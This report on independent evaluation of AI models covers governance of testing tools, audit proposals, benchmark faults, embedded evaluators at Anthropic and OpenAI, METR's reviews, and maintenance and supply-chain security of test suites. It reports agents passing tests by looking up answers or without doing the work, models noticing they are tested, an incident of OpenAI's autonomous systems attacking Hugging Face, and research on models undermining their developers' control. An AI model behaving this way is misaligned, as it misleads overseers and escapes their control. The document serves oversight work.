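The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It also renamed its institute in 2025, dropping the word "safety". The White House has since set up a voluntary testing framework and, according to Curi, prefers that the industry police itself. An official told Curi that the leading companies needed to agree on what they wanted. This leaves the companies with much influence over tests of their own models.

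The framework's secrecy has also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported in September that the suit alleged the framework could hide corruption and the manipulation of AI systems. The advocacy group Protect Democracy criticised the framework, and the agencies had revealed very little about how they tested advanced models. The allegation is not evidence that anyone manipulated a model. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published hacking test could help attackers. But the agencies could describe who chooses the tests, what happens after a failure and how officials handle conflicts of interest without revealing any test questions.

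A lawsuit can force a public body to disclose or defend a decision. Ruby Central's critics had no equivalent way to obtain its board minutes. But courts are slow, and a tool's users may need an answer before its next release.

### A clearinghouse between developers and auditors

An AI developer usually decides which outsiders examine its models. Suppose an evaluator gets 40% of its income from one developer. It could lose that income if a harsh report led the developer to hire someone else next time. Even an honest evaluator may therefore word a doubtful finding more gently.

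The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body to break this link. The clearinghouse would oversee the firms that audit AI, set minimum standards and accredit the firms that met them. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund it. The clearinghouse would assign the auditor for each audit, so the developer in the example couldn't respond to the harsh report by choosing a more lenient auditor the next year.

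Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with financial audits, in which accredited outside firms check public companies' accounts under an independent board's supervision. The comparison supports accrediting auditors more than it supports assigning them neutrally, since public companies generally choose their own auditors from the approved firms. The clearinghouse would therefore separate auditors from the companies they examine more than the financial system does.

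If the fee is opt-in, the developer with the most to hide has the least reason to join. The proposal would work better if a law, an insurer or large customers required an assigned audit. It is also vulnerable to political influence. The authors want private auditors to do the examinations because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse would choose and accredit those auditors, so an administration that controlled it could still favour friendly firms. Assigning qualified auditors at random and keeping a public record of every assignment would reduce this risk.

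The clearinghouse also wouldn't by itself make the tools independent. An auditor it assigned to OpenAI could still run the tests with Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns. Accreditation standards could require auditors to disclose who owns their harness and judge model, and to repeat important results with tools the audited company doesn't control.

### Who holds each kind of control

The table compares the usual position in each form, with a vendor for contrast. Individual projects can divide the powers differently.

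| Kind of control | Foundation with company members | Nonprofit that runs the tool | Government body | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for new versions | Project leaders, within the foundation's rules on open licences | The board or managers | Officials | The company, if it has enough rights over the code |
| Rights over contributors' code | Contributors often keep the copyright, as in MCP | Depends on the agreement contributors sign | Depends on the agreement contributors sign | Often includes the right to relicense |
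| Name | The foundation, once the transfer is complete | The nonprofit, unless maintainers have a competing claim | The state | The company |
| Approval of changes | Maintainers, whose leaders may share an employer | Staff and maintainers they accept | Officials and approved outsiders | Employees |
| Packages, updates and hosting | The project, often with help from members | The nonprofit | The public body or its contractors | The company |
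| Private test data | A poor fit if members' models take the test | A good fit if its funding is independent | A good fit, especially for classified material | A conflict if its own models take the test |
| Maintainers' pay | Mostly their employers | Donations, grants and fees | Taxes | Sales and investors |
| Votes | Mostly the members that pay most | A board that may choose its own successors | Voters, indirectly through ministers | Owners |
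| Appeal | Senior maintainers, and the foundation on legal matters | Often only the board that made the decision | Ministers, the legislature and the courts | Whatever the customer's contract allows |

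## What outsiders can check

An independent steward makes a fair test more likely, but people who doubt a score still need a way to check it. How much they can check depends on whether they can read the code, see the test data, rerun the test, inspect the logs and access the model. An open licence on the harness guarantees only that they can read the code.

### Five levels of access

Suppose an AI developer reports that its new model completed 124 of 200 hacking tasks, or 62%. An outsider who reads the test harness's code finds that the model gets three attempts at each task and has to succeed only once. The score is correct but means less than most readers would assume.

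An outsider with the test data can see that ten of the tasks closely follow a public tutorial, which the model may have memorised. Rerunning the test gives 118 passes, or 59%, which is within the normal variation between runs, but a rerun repeats the test's faults. An outsider with the logs can see that in 14 of the original passes the model never broke into anything, because it found the hidden string in a file left over from an earlier task. That leaves 110 real passes, or 55%. An outsider with access to the model can read its unedited reasoning and see that it often recognised the exercise as a test, so it might behave differently in real use.

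| Access to | What outsiders can check | What they may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Prompts, limits and scoring rules | Whether the published score came from this code |
| Test data | Wrong answers, impossible tasks, questions copied from public sources | How the model answered |
| A rerun | Whether the score repeats | Whether the passes were genuine |
| Logs | How the model earned each pass | What it does in situations the test left out |
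| The model | Its reasoning, its earlier versions and its results on new tests | How the company uses and supervises it |

Anyone can read Petri's code, but an auditor model generates each conversation, so only the logs show what it wrote. Outsiders can also have access to one of the later levels without the earlier ones. For example, a company can get its model's FrontierMath score from Epoch AI without seeing the questions.

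### Faults that inspection has found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for faults in tests of AI agents. They collected 17 popular tests, wrote a checklist and applied it to ten of them. When they found a problem, they ran an experiment to measure its effect. In seven of the ten tests, an agent could pass without the ability in question or fail despite having it. The scorer could misjudge the outcome in seven of the ten, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

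The simplest fault was in τ-bench, which includes customer-service tasks for an airline. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the agent is supposed to recognise this. The scorer counted an empty reply as a success on these tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

KernelBench asks models to write fast programs for AI chips. It runs each program on random inputs and compares the output with that of a correct program. This check can miss errors if the inputs are too alike. For example, if the correct program turns every negative number into zero and all the inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. Zhu and colleagues found that such weak checks overstated models' ability to write correct programs by 31 percentage points.

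| Test | Fault | Effect | What an outsider needs to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Empty replies pass impossible tasks | 38% for an agent that does nothing | Permission to run the test |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | An agent can pass without doing the work | Scores of up to 100% | The test's working environment |
| KernelBench (programs for AI chips) | The inputs are too limited | 31 points too high | The checking code and the models' programs |
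| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The scorer matches text too loosely | 5.2% too high | The expected answers and the models' replies |

Open code made most of these faults easier to find, but only the one in KernelBench clearly required reading the code. Anyone allowed to submit an agent to τ-bench could have found its fault by submitting one that does nothing. This check takes almost no effort, and the owner of a closed test could let outsiders run it without revealing any questions.

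All ten tests came from the open-source part of the list, so the study doesn't show whether closed tests have fewer faults. The owners of closed tests may have been more careful, or outsiders may have had no chance to look for faults.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to fix CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit known security flaws, while it was in development. This reduced the test's overestimate of agents' ability by 33 percentage points. The score matters for safety because a developer might hold back a model that does well.

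Other faults appear only in the logs. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine tests through one shared harness, so that differences between harnesses would not affect the comparison. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. When they searched the logs with a language model's help, they found agents that had looked up the test on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Neither the code nor the final score would have revealed this, because a looked-up answer gets the same mark as one the agent worked out.

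All the logs are public, and they contain 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of text, each a little shorter than a word). A person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 60 years to finish them. Outsiders therefore have to search the logs with a model or read a sample. If a fault affects 5% of the runs, 60 randomly chosen logs have about a 95% chance of including at least one example.

The scoring fault in CyberSecEval 4 that the maintainers fixed in April 2026 would also have been visible in the logs, which show the judge's reply beside the recorded failure. The open code let people find the cause and confirm the repair.

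Some of the evidence in safety reports comes from sources other than software, such as surveys. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey about how people used them. METR (2026), which had received non-public material from Anthropic, found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Someone who saw only the published summary could hardly have noticed this. METR called the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that came out after the report, including METR's own tests.

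### Good reasons to keep a test closed

Test questions and answers that are online can end up in a model's training data by accident. The model may then recall the answers instead of working them out, and its score will overstate its ability. Developers can also deliberately train models to do well on a published test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. Gaming a safety test is worse than gaming a mathematics test, because a model that behaves well only on familiar questions could pass and still be dangerous.

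Publishing some tests would make their scores easier to check, but it would also increase the risk of harm. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs an answer key, and that key would be useful to someone trying to make such a weapon. A hacking test may contain a working attack on software that people still use.

Developers also have to protect unreleased models and training details. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, while other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. Companies can abuse claims of commercial sensitivity to hide embarrassing results. But if a rival could copy a training method from a safety report, developers would have an incentive to disclose less.

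A test's owner can keep most of the questions secret and still publish the scoring code, a few sample questions and the score of an agent that does nothing. When the owner retires the test, it can publish the rest, unless the material is dangerous. Until then, someone has to hold the secret questions, and FrontierMath shows why it matters who else can see them.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

As the owner of FrontierMath's 300 core problems, OpenAI could see the solutions to all but 50. Other developers had no such access, so OpenAI could in principle have gained an advantage on the test by studying or training on those solutions.

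In December 2024 OpenAI announced that an early version of its model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025, it solved about 10%. Epoch AI suggested innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better set-up, and the two tests used different selections of problems. The released model also differed from the early one.

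These explanations are plausible, and a company that had trained on the answers would probably have released a model that did better. But outsiders couldn't settle the matter, because they didn't have the problems, OpenAI's logs, or the early model. Epoch AI's test was valuable because it gave the public a second score from someone other than the developer.

The withheld problems provide another check. If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI could see than on the other 50, it may have learned the answers. Suppose it solves 100 of the 250 (40%) but only 12 of the 50 (24%). If the two sets were equally hard, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But if it solves 16 of the 50 (32%), a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 29% of the time. With only 50 withheld problems, this check can detect heavy memorisation but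 can easily miss a small advantage.

A larger withheld set would help, but it would be better if no developer could see any of the answers. A developer can pay for a test without seeing it if the contract leaves the questions with an organisation that doesn't build models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, most outside testers got access only to the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. And the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and nobody can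 test these by sending prompts to a model.

METR's June 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 shows the limits of evaluating a model from outside the company that built it. METR (2026) used Anthropic's API to give the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR couldn't use the tasks to measure how much more it could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on background knowledge and a little extra information from Anthropic.

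Outside testers' right to publish was also weak. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its contracts at the time, which required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said that it checked for confidential information and factual errors, and that payment never depended on the results, but it could still prevent publication.

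In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had started with METR. Six METR staff can use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

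OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, each under separate terms. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the terms that Apollo Research and Transluce have at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with no announced end | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts |
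| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo will examine training, tests and internal use, and will assess whether someone reading a model's reasoning would notice such an attempt. Under a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.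 If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI from having to answer for one employee's mistaken remark. It could also suppress a true warning if the only evidence for it is what somebody said. Readers would know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but probably not what it was.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's restrictions. Transluce's staff will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with its raw reasoning, but they can't publish results about it. The public will therefore learn nothing directly about the models that only an embedded evaluator can reach.

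Two other terms reduce the damage. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so a body above the company's managers will know what the public report leaves out. Transluce can also request more access during the pilot and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

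The other two assessors have different roles. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), looking for misbehaviour that the company's own checks missed. It can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's findings may make the models safer without telling outsiders much about the company.

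### How far the access falls short

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks evaluators need both kinds of access, because employees can tell them what they have overlooked. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

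OpenAI told NPR that it expects the relationships to deepen and that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. That is a reasonable way to start a pilot, but it isn't what Sam Altman promised in September. The four agreements are still better than the 2025 contracts, since assessors can now publish unwelcome conclusions and describe the limits on their work.

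METR's access at Anthropic appears broader than any of these, but nobody can compare the two companies properly until both have produced reports under their new terms. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as broad access. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models.

### What METR's reviews could establish

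METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and these reviews are the best evidence so far of what an outside reader can add. The October 2026 review concerns the danger that a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, does serious harm while working on important tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about this danger, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms. The report mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it calls "Model 2", which most readers cannot test.

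Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low in July 2026. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They trusted the safeguards and the alignment training less, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

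This difference in reasoning matters more than the shared conclusion, and a reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss it. If a model is safe because it lacks some ability, the next model may not be safe. Assurance based on working safeguards may last longer.

Reading the internal version of the report changed the authors' view of one important point. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Other outsiders could not have learned this by studying the public report more carefully.

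Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but they couldn't check the logs behind that evidence or run experiments on Model 2. If Anthropic's staff had overlooked a whole class of failures, the reviewers would probably have missed it too. They describe their work as relatively lightweight, and it predates METR's new access.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. It made no redactions, and METR reports that none of its conclusions changed. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism in this case, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a finding that threatened a major release.

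Two weeks later METR published a deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

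In an accompanying review, METR compared the data with Anthropic's risk report. METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two in the public version of its report. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

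The public statement was accurate, but it gave a clearer impression than the evidence justified. METR could correct that impression only because it had seen the private numbers. Readers now have to trust METR about the redacted evidence, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has less reason to make Anthropic look good, but readers still can't repeat the analysis themselves.

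Cotra worries about relying on such judgements at all. Auditing works best when a company makes a precise claim and the auditor has an accepted method for checking it. Research on how people might lose control of AI has few accepted methods, so two competent evaluators could read the same evidence and disagree. If most of that evidence is secret, other researchers can't help settle the disagreement or develop better methods. Her argument is a reason to publish more evidence, though it doesn't make private access useless in the meantime.

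### From invited guests to auditors

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "no". Besides criticizing METR's social ties to the companies, Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives. The objection about staff has some force, since six people can follow only part of what a large company does. METR's later reviews weaken the suggestion that it will endorse whatever Anthropic writes, but they don't address the objection about authority. METR can publish a warning, but it can't delay a release, and it works inside Anthropic only with Anthropic's permission.

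Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners get their powers from the law, so a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the result. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage, has proposed a more formal system. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing information isn't enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would get deep, secure access to that information, check the developer's claims, and compare its practices with agreed standards.

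AVERI grades audits at four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's conduct, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Readers could use these levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, which they can't judge from the word "independent". Transluce's six-week pilot seems to belong near the bottom. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic goes further but still depends on the company's cooperation.

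A high grade would be expensive, and very few organisations have the skills to earn it. Someone also needs to enforce the scale, because otherwise a developer could choose the lowest level and advertise that it had passed an audit. A law or a large customer could require a higher level for the most capable models.

### Checking a result without the weights

Technical methods can provide some assurance without giving outsiders a copy of the model. The simplest is a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights before a test. In a later dispute, an auditor on the developer's premises can recompute the hash to check whether the file is the same. The owner of a secret test can also publish a hash of its questions beforehand, to prove later that it didn't change them after seeing the results.

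A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't prove that the developer ran that file in the test. Secure hardware can help. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read, and issue a signed statement of which program ran. The developer would load its encrypted weights there, the test's owner would load its encrypted questions, and only the score would come out. For FrontierMath, this would allow Epoch AI to test an unreleased model without OpenAI seeing the questions or Epoch AI seeing the weights. Both would have to trust the chip's maker, and very large models need many such chips working together.

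Cryptographic proofs can reduce the need to trust the hardware. The developer computes a proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. But producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so the method suits a small classifier better than a long test of a large model.

These methods confirm that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test, but not that the test was any good. An agent that did nothing on τ-bench would still have passed 38% of the airline tasks, and the hardware would have certified the result. If only the score leaves the protected area, nobody can read the logs to find out why the agent passed. The two sides need to agree beforehand that an auditor may inspect a sample of the logs, even if nobody else can.

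## Who pays for maintenance and who keeps the code secure

A test that passed every outside check this year may not work next year. The packages it relies on change, new models need support, and users report bugs that need fixing. This maintenance costs very little compared with training a model, but few funders want to pay for it. When too little of it is done, tests give wrong scores and attackers can more easily insert harmful code.

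Inspect Evals, the public collection of tests for the UK government's Inspect harness, had this problem while several governments were using it.

### Inspect Evals on 1.2 posts

In September 2025 the collection had more than 90 tests, and its users included the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and the research organisation RAND. Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, maintained it under contract to the UK institute. In an appeal for funds that month, Arcadia Impact said it had asked the institute to increase its capacity from 1.5 full-time posts to 3, but the new contract, worth £53,000 for September to November, paid for only 1.2. It attributed the shortfall to budget constraints and a new requirement to take 20% VAT out of the price.

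The maintainers had promised to answer bug reports and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) within three days. They calculated from past data that meeting this deadline more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering time, but they expected to have under 45. These figures appear to be weekly, since 1.2 full-time posts come to about 48 hours a week. The 68-hour estimate excluded urgent requests, which sometimes needed an answer within a day, and any growth in demand.

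Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 to cover the gap and got it through Manifund, a site where selected people, called regrantors, give away donors' money. That brought the three-month budget to about £90,000, enough for roughly three positions. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 but wrote that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The UK AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year. Annualized, the £53,000 contract is about 0.3% of that.

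Maintainers spend much of their time checking tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how groups of five to ten volunteers spent five weeks copying tests from research papers into the collection. They ran each copy on a leading model and investigated if the score differed from the published one by more than 5%. This happened fairly often, because researchers tend not to publish the exact settings they used. To save money, volunteers often ran only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would cover. On a sample of 100 questions, a model with a true score of 70% will miss that figure by more than five points nearly a quarter of the time, so chance alone must have triggered some of these investigations. The manual checks also had to start again whenever somebody updated a test.

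The shortage affected users. Six people at the UK institute and two at the US centre sent detailed feedback in September 2025. They reported tests that crashed and tests that failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured or because nobody had noticed a model cheating. Some users ran their own checks before trusting a test, so several teams were doing the same work. Some tests stopped working when Hugging Face's software moved to version 4.0.0.

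A silent failure is worse than a crash, which only wastes time, because it can mislead a government. If a hacking test gives the model a broken tool, the model fails tasks it could have done, and the report makes it look safer than it is. An appeal for money tends to emphasize problems, and this one also included praise from contributors, one of whom said that reviews usually came within 24 hours. But the complaints carry weight because they came from people who were using these tests before model releases.

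Some of the work was barely paid. Anthony Duong, an independent programmer, had 56 pull requests accepted across the Inspect projects in seven months, 25 of them in Inspect Evals. He had received two $10,000 grants and worked unpaid for five of those months while looking for longer-term funding. He put the equivalent industry salary at about $15,000 a month, so the grants came to less than a fifth of the market rate for his work. Meridian Labs later based two of its packages on things he had built. Projects can't rely on work this poorly paid, because most programmers can't afford to do it for long.

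### From a collection to a register

The collection had grown to more than 120 tests by May 2026, when the maintainers changed how new ones were added. Since 8 May, contributors have had to keep a new test's code in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons. Tests need fixed package versions to keep their results from changing over time, but two tests in one collection may need different versions of the same package. Users also want reliable tests, but thoroughly checking every submission discouraged contributors and took more work than the maintainers could sustain. The collection of installation packages for Helm, a tool used with Kubernetes, had already outgrown a single repository in the same way.

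The register solves the first problem well. Each test now installs separately, so updating one can't break another. The second problem has mostly moved to individual repositories, where new tests are now kept. Tests no longer have to meet the old quality standards to be included, and users get information about a test's quality instead of a guarantee. Inspect Evals was originally justified as a way to spare researchers from using unmaintained code from individual repositories. New tests could become unmaintained in the same way, since their developers may lose interest once the paper is out.

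Each entry in the Inspect Evals register points to one exact version of the outside code, so the author can't quietly change a listed test. For new tests and significant changes, Anthropic's Claude reviews the code for password theft, cryptocurrency mining and other dangerous behaviour, and checks that the description matches what the test does. A maintainer can overrule it. These checks are sensible for a small team, but using Claude makes the register depend on Anthropic, whose models are evaluated on many of the tests.

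The project also has a new maintainer, Generality Labs, which is a London nonprofit like its predecessor, Arcadia Impact. Jay Bailey, the project's technical lead, mentioned a restructuring while Arcadia Impact still held the contract. The package listing doesn't include a funder. Work has continued, with the version number going from 0.22 to 0.30 between 25 September and 23 November 2026.

By that September release, Inspect Evals was already accepting code only from a short list of pre-approved contributors. Earlier, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* had introduced the project as a repository of "community contributed" tests, and Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* had welcomed bug fixes from anyone. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) announces the rule without giving a reason, although it explains that logs from users help the team judge how serious a fault is. The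 most likely explanation is that the team had too much to review, as at other projects this year, but it may also have been worried about security.

Maintenance also includes keeping the evidence behind old results. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) took a fixed copy of the collection and tried to reconstruct a published claim for each of 124 tests from stored evidence, but succeeded for only 14. In the main group of failures, 47 lacked a link between the claim and the specific evidence behind it, 35 lacked the model results needed for a comparison, and nine lacked the judge model's decisions.

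Most of the 110 tests can still run, and many of the original claims came from researchers who never gave the maintainers their logs. But a new run can't show what happened in the original one. That evidence matters because the same outcomes can produce different rankings depending on how they are counted. On AgentDojo, which measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent, the published counting method shows attacks succeeding 21% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27% against GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented method, the rates are 32% and 20%, which reverses the order of the two models. Claude 3.5 did best under both methods. The register now has a place to record which version of the code produced a reported result, which should make claims about new tests easier to reconstruct.

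### What happened to older security infrastructure

Inspect Evals has had slow reviews and unreliable tests, but so far no disaster. Older projects with similar staffing have had much worse problems.

OpenSSL encrypts a large share of the internet's traffic. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a vulnerable server's memory at a time, possibly including passwords and private keys. The bug had been in released versions for two years. OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and about $2,000 a year in donations, and got most of its income from consulting and support contracts. Technology companies that already depended on OpenSSL, and could have afforded to fund it earlier, pledged $3.9 million over three years only after the disclosure. The money went to a Linux Foundation programme for neglected projects, which paid for two full-time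 OpenSSL developers.

Ingress NGINX, which directs outside traffic to applications running on Kubernetes, had no such rescue. It belonged to the Kubernetes project and so to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, whose members include some of the richest companies in the world. Kubernetes' leaders estimated that about half of cloud-native systems relied on it, but for years only one or two people developed it, in the evenings and at weekends. In March 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker take over a whole cluster of machines. That November the project announced that it would stop all work, including security fixes, in March 2026. A planned replacement had never attracted enough developers either. The foundation protected the name and the licence, as it had done for NATS, but that protection did not provide developers to fix bugs.

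The CVE programme gives each publicly known security flaw a number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs it under contract to a US government agency. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. The agency extended it at the last moment, for 11 months, and the programme kept going after that. The programme was used worldwide but was at risk because it relied on one funder and one renewal date, not because of any problem with its staff or software. Members of its board responded by setting up a separate foundation to look for other income.

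Let's Encrypt has done much better. Since 2015 it has given websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections for free. Around 2019 it had 13 full-time staff and a budget of roughly $3.5 million while serving more than 150 million websites, or about two cents a site. Software does nearly all the issuing and renewing, so the cost rises slowly as the number of users grows. Many sponsors fund it, including browser makers and hosting companies whose own products work better when the web is encrypted. Losing one sponsor would hurt the service but not close it.

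| Project | Capacity | Main source of money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals, September 2025 | 1.2 posts | One government contract | Emergency grants, then a smaller role |
| OpenSSL, early 2014 | One full-time developer | Consulting and support | Heartbleed, then pledges from companies |
| Ingress NGINX, 2025 | One or two people in their spare time | None for the main work | Retired in March 2026 |
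| CVE, April 2025 | MITRE's contracted staff | One government contract | Extended on the last day |
| Let's Encrypt, about 2019 | 13 posts | Many sponsors | Still running |

For AI safety tests, the sponsorship is easier to copy than the automation. Certificates are similar enough to issue automatically, but someone who understands the subject has to decide whether each new test measures the right thing. The sponsors' interests also differ, because an AI developer might gain from an easy test, while a browser maker gains nothing from a badly issued certificate.

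### How attackers use a tired maintainer

Underfunding also creates an opening for attackers. XZ Utils, a file compression tool, is part of most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches.

In 2022 other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to add another maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan was the obvious person to help and gradually gained the right to approve changes and publish releases.

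In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on affected Linux servers through their remote login program. The harmful code was hidden among the software's test files. The script that activated it was in the release archives that Linux distributors download but not in the public repository, so a person who read only the repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March because logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached only test versions of the main Linux distributions.

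Every step depended on Collin having too little time. A second paid maintainer would have made the complaints less convincing and could have compared the release with the public code. Inspect Evals' rule about approved contributors gives limited protection against this kind of attack, because Jia Tan, after two years of good patches, would have been near the top of any list of people to approve. Two better protections are to require that two people from different organisations agree to each release, and to have a machine build the release from the public code. The first takes time that a team with 1.2 posts doesn't have.

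Attackers can also steal maintainers' credentials. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface, so it often runs on machines that hold the access keys for all of them. In March 2026 attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and keys. The malicious code in one version ran as soon as Python started, even if the user's program never called LiteLLM. The attackers had got LiteLLM's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM project ran on its code. The Python Package Index removed both versions the same day.

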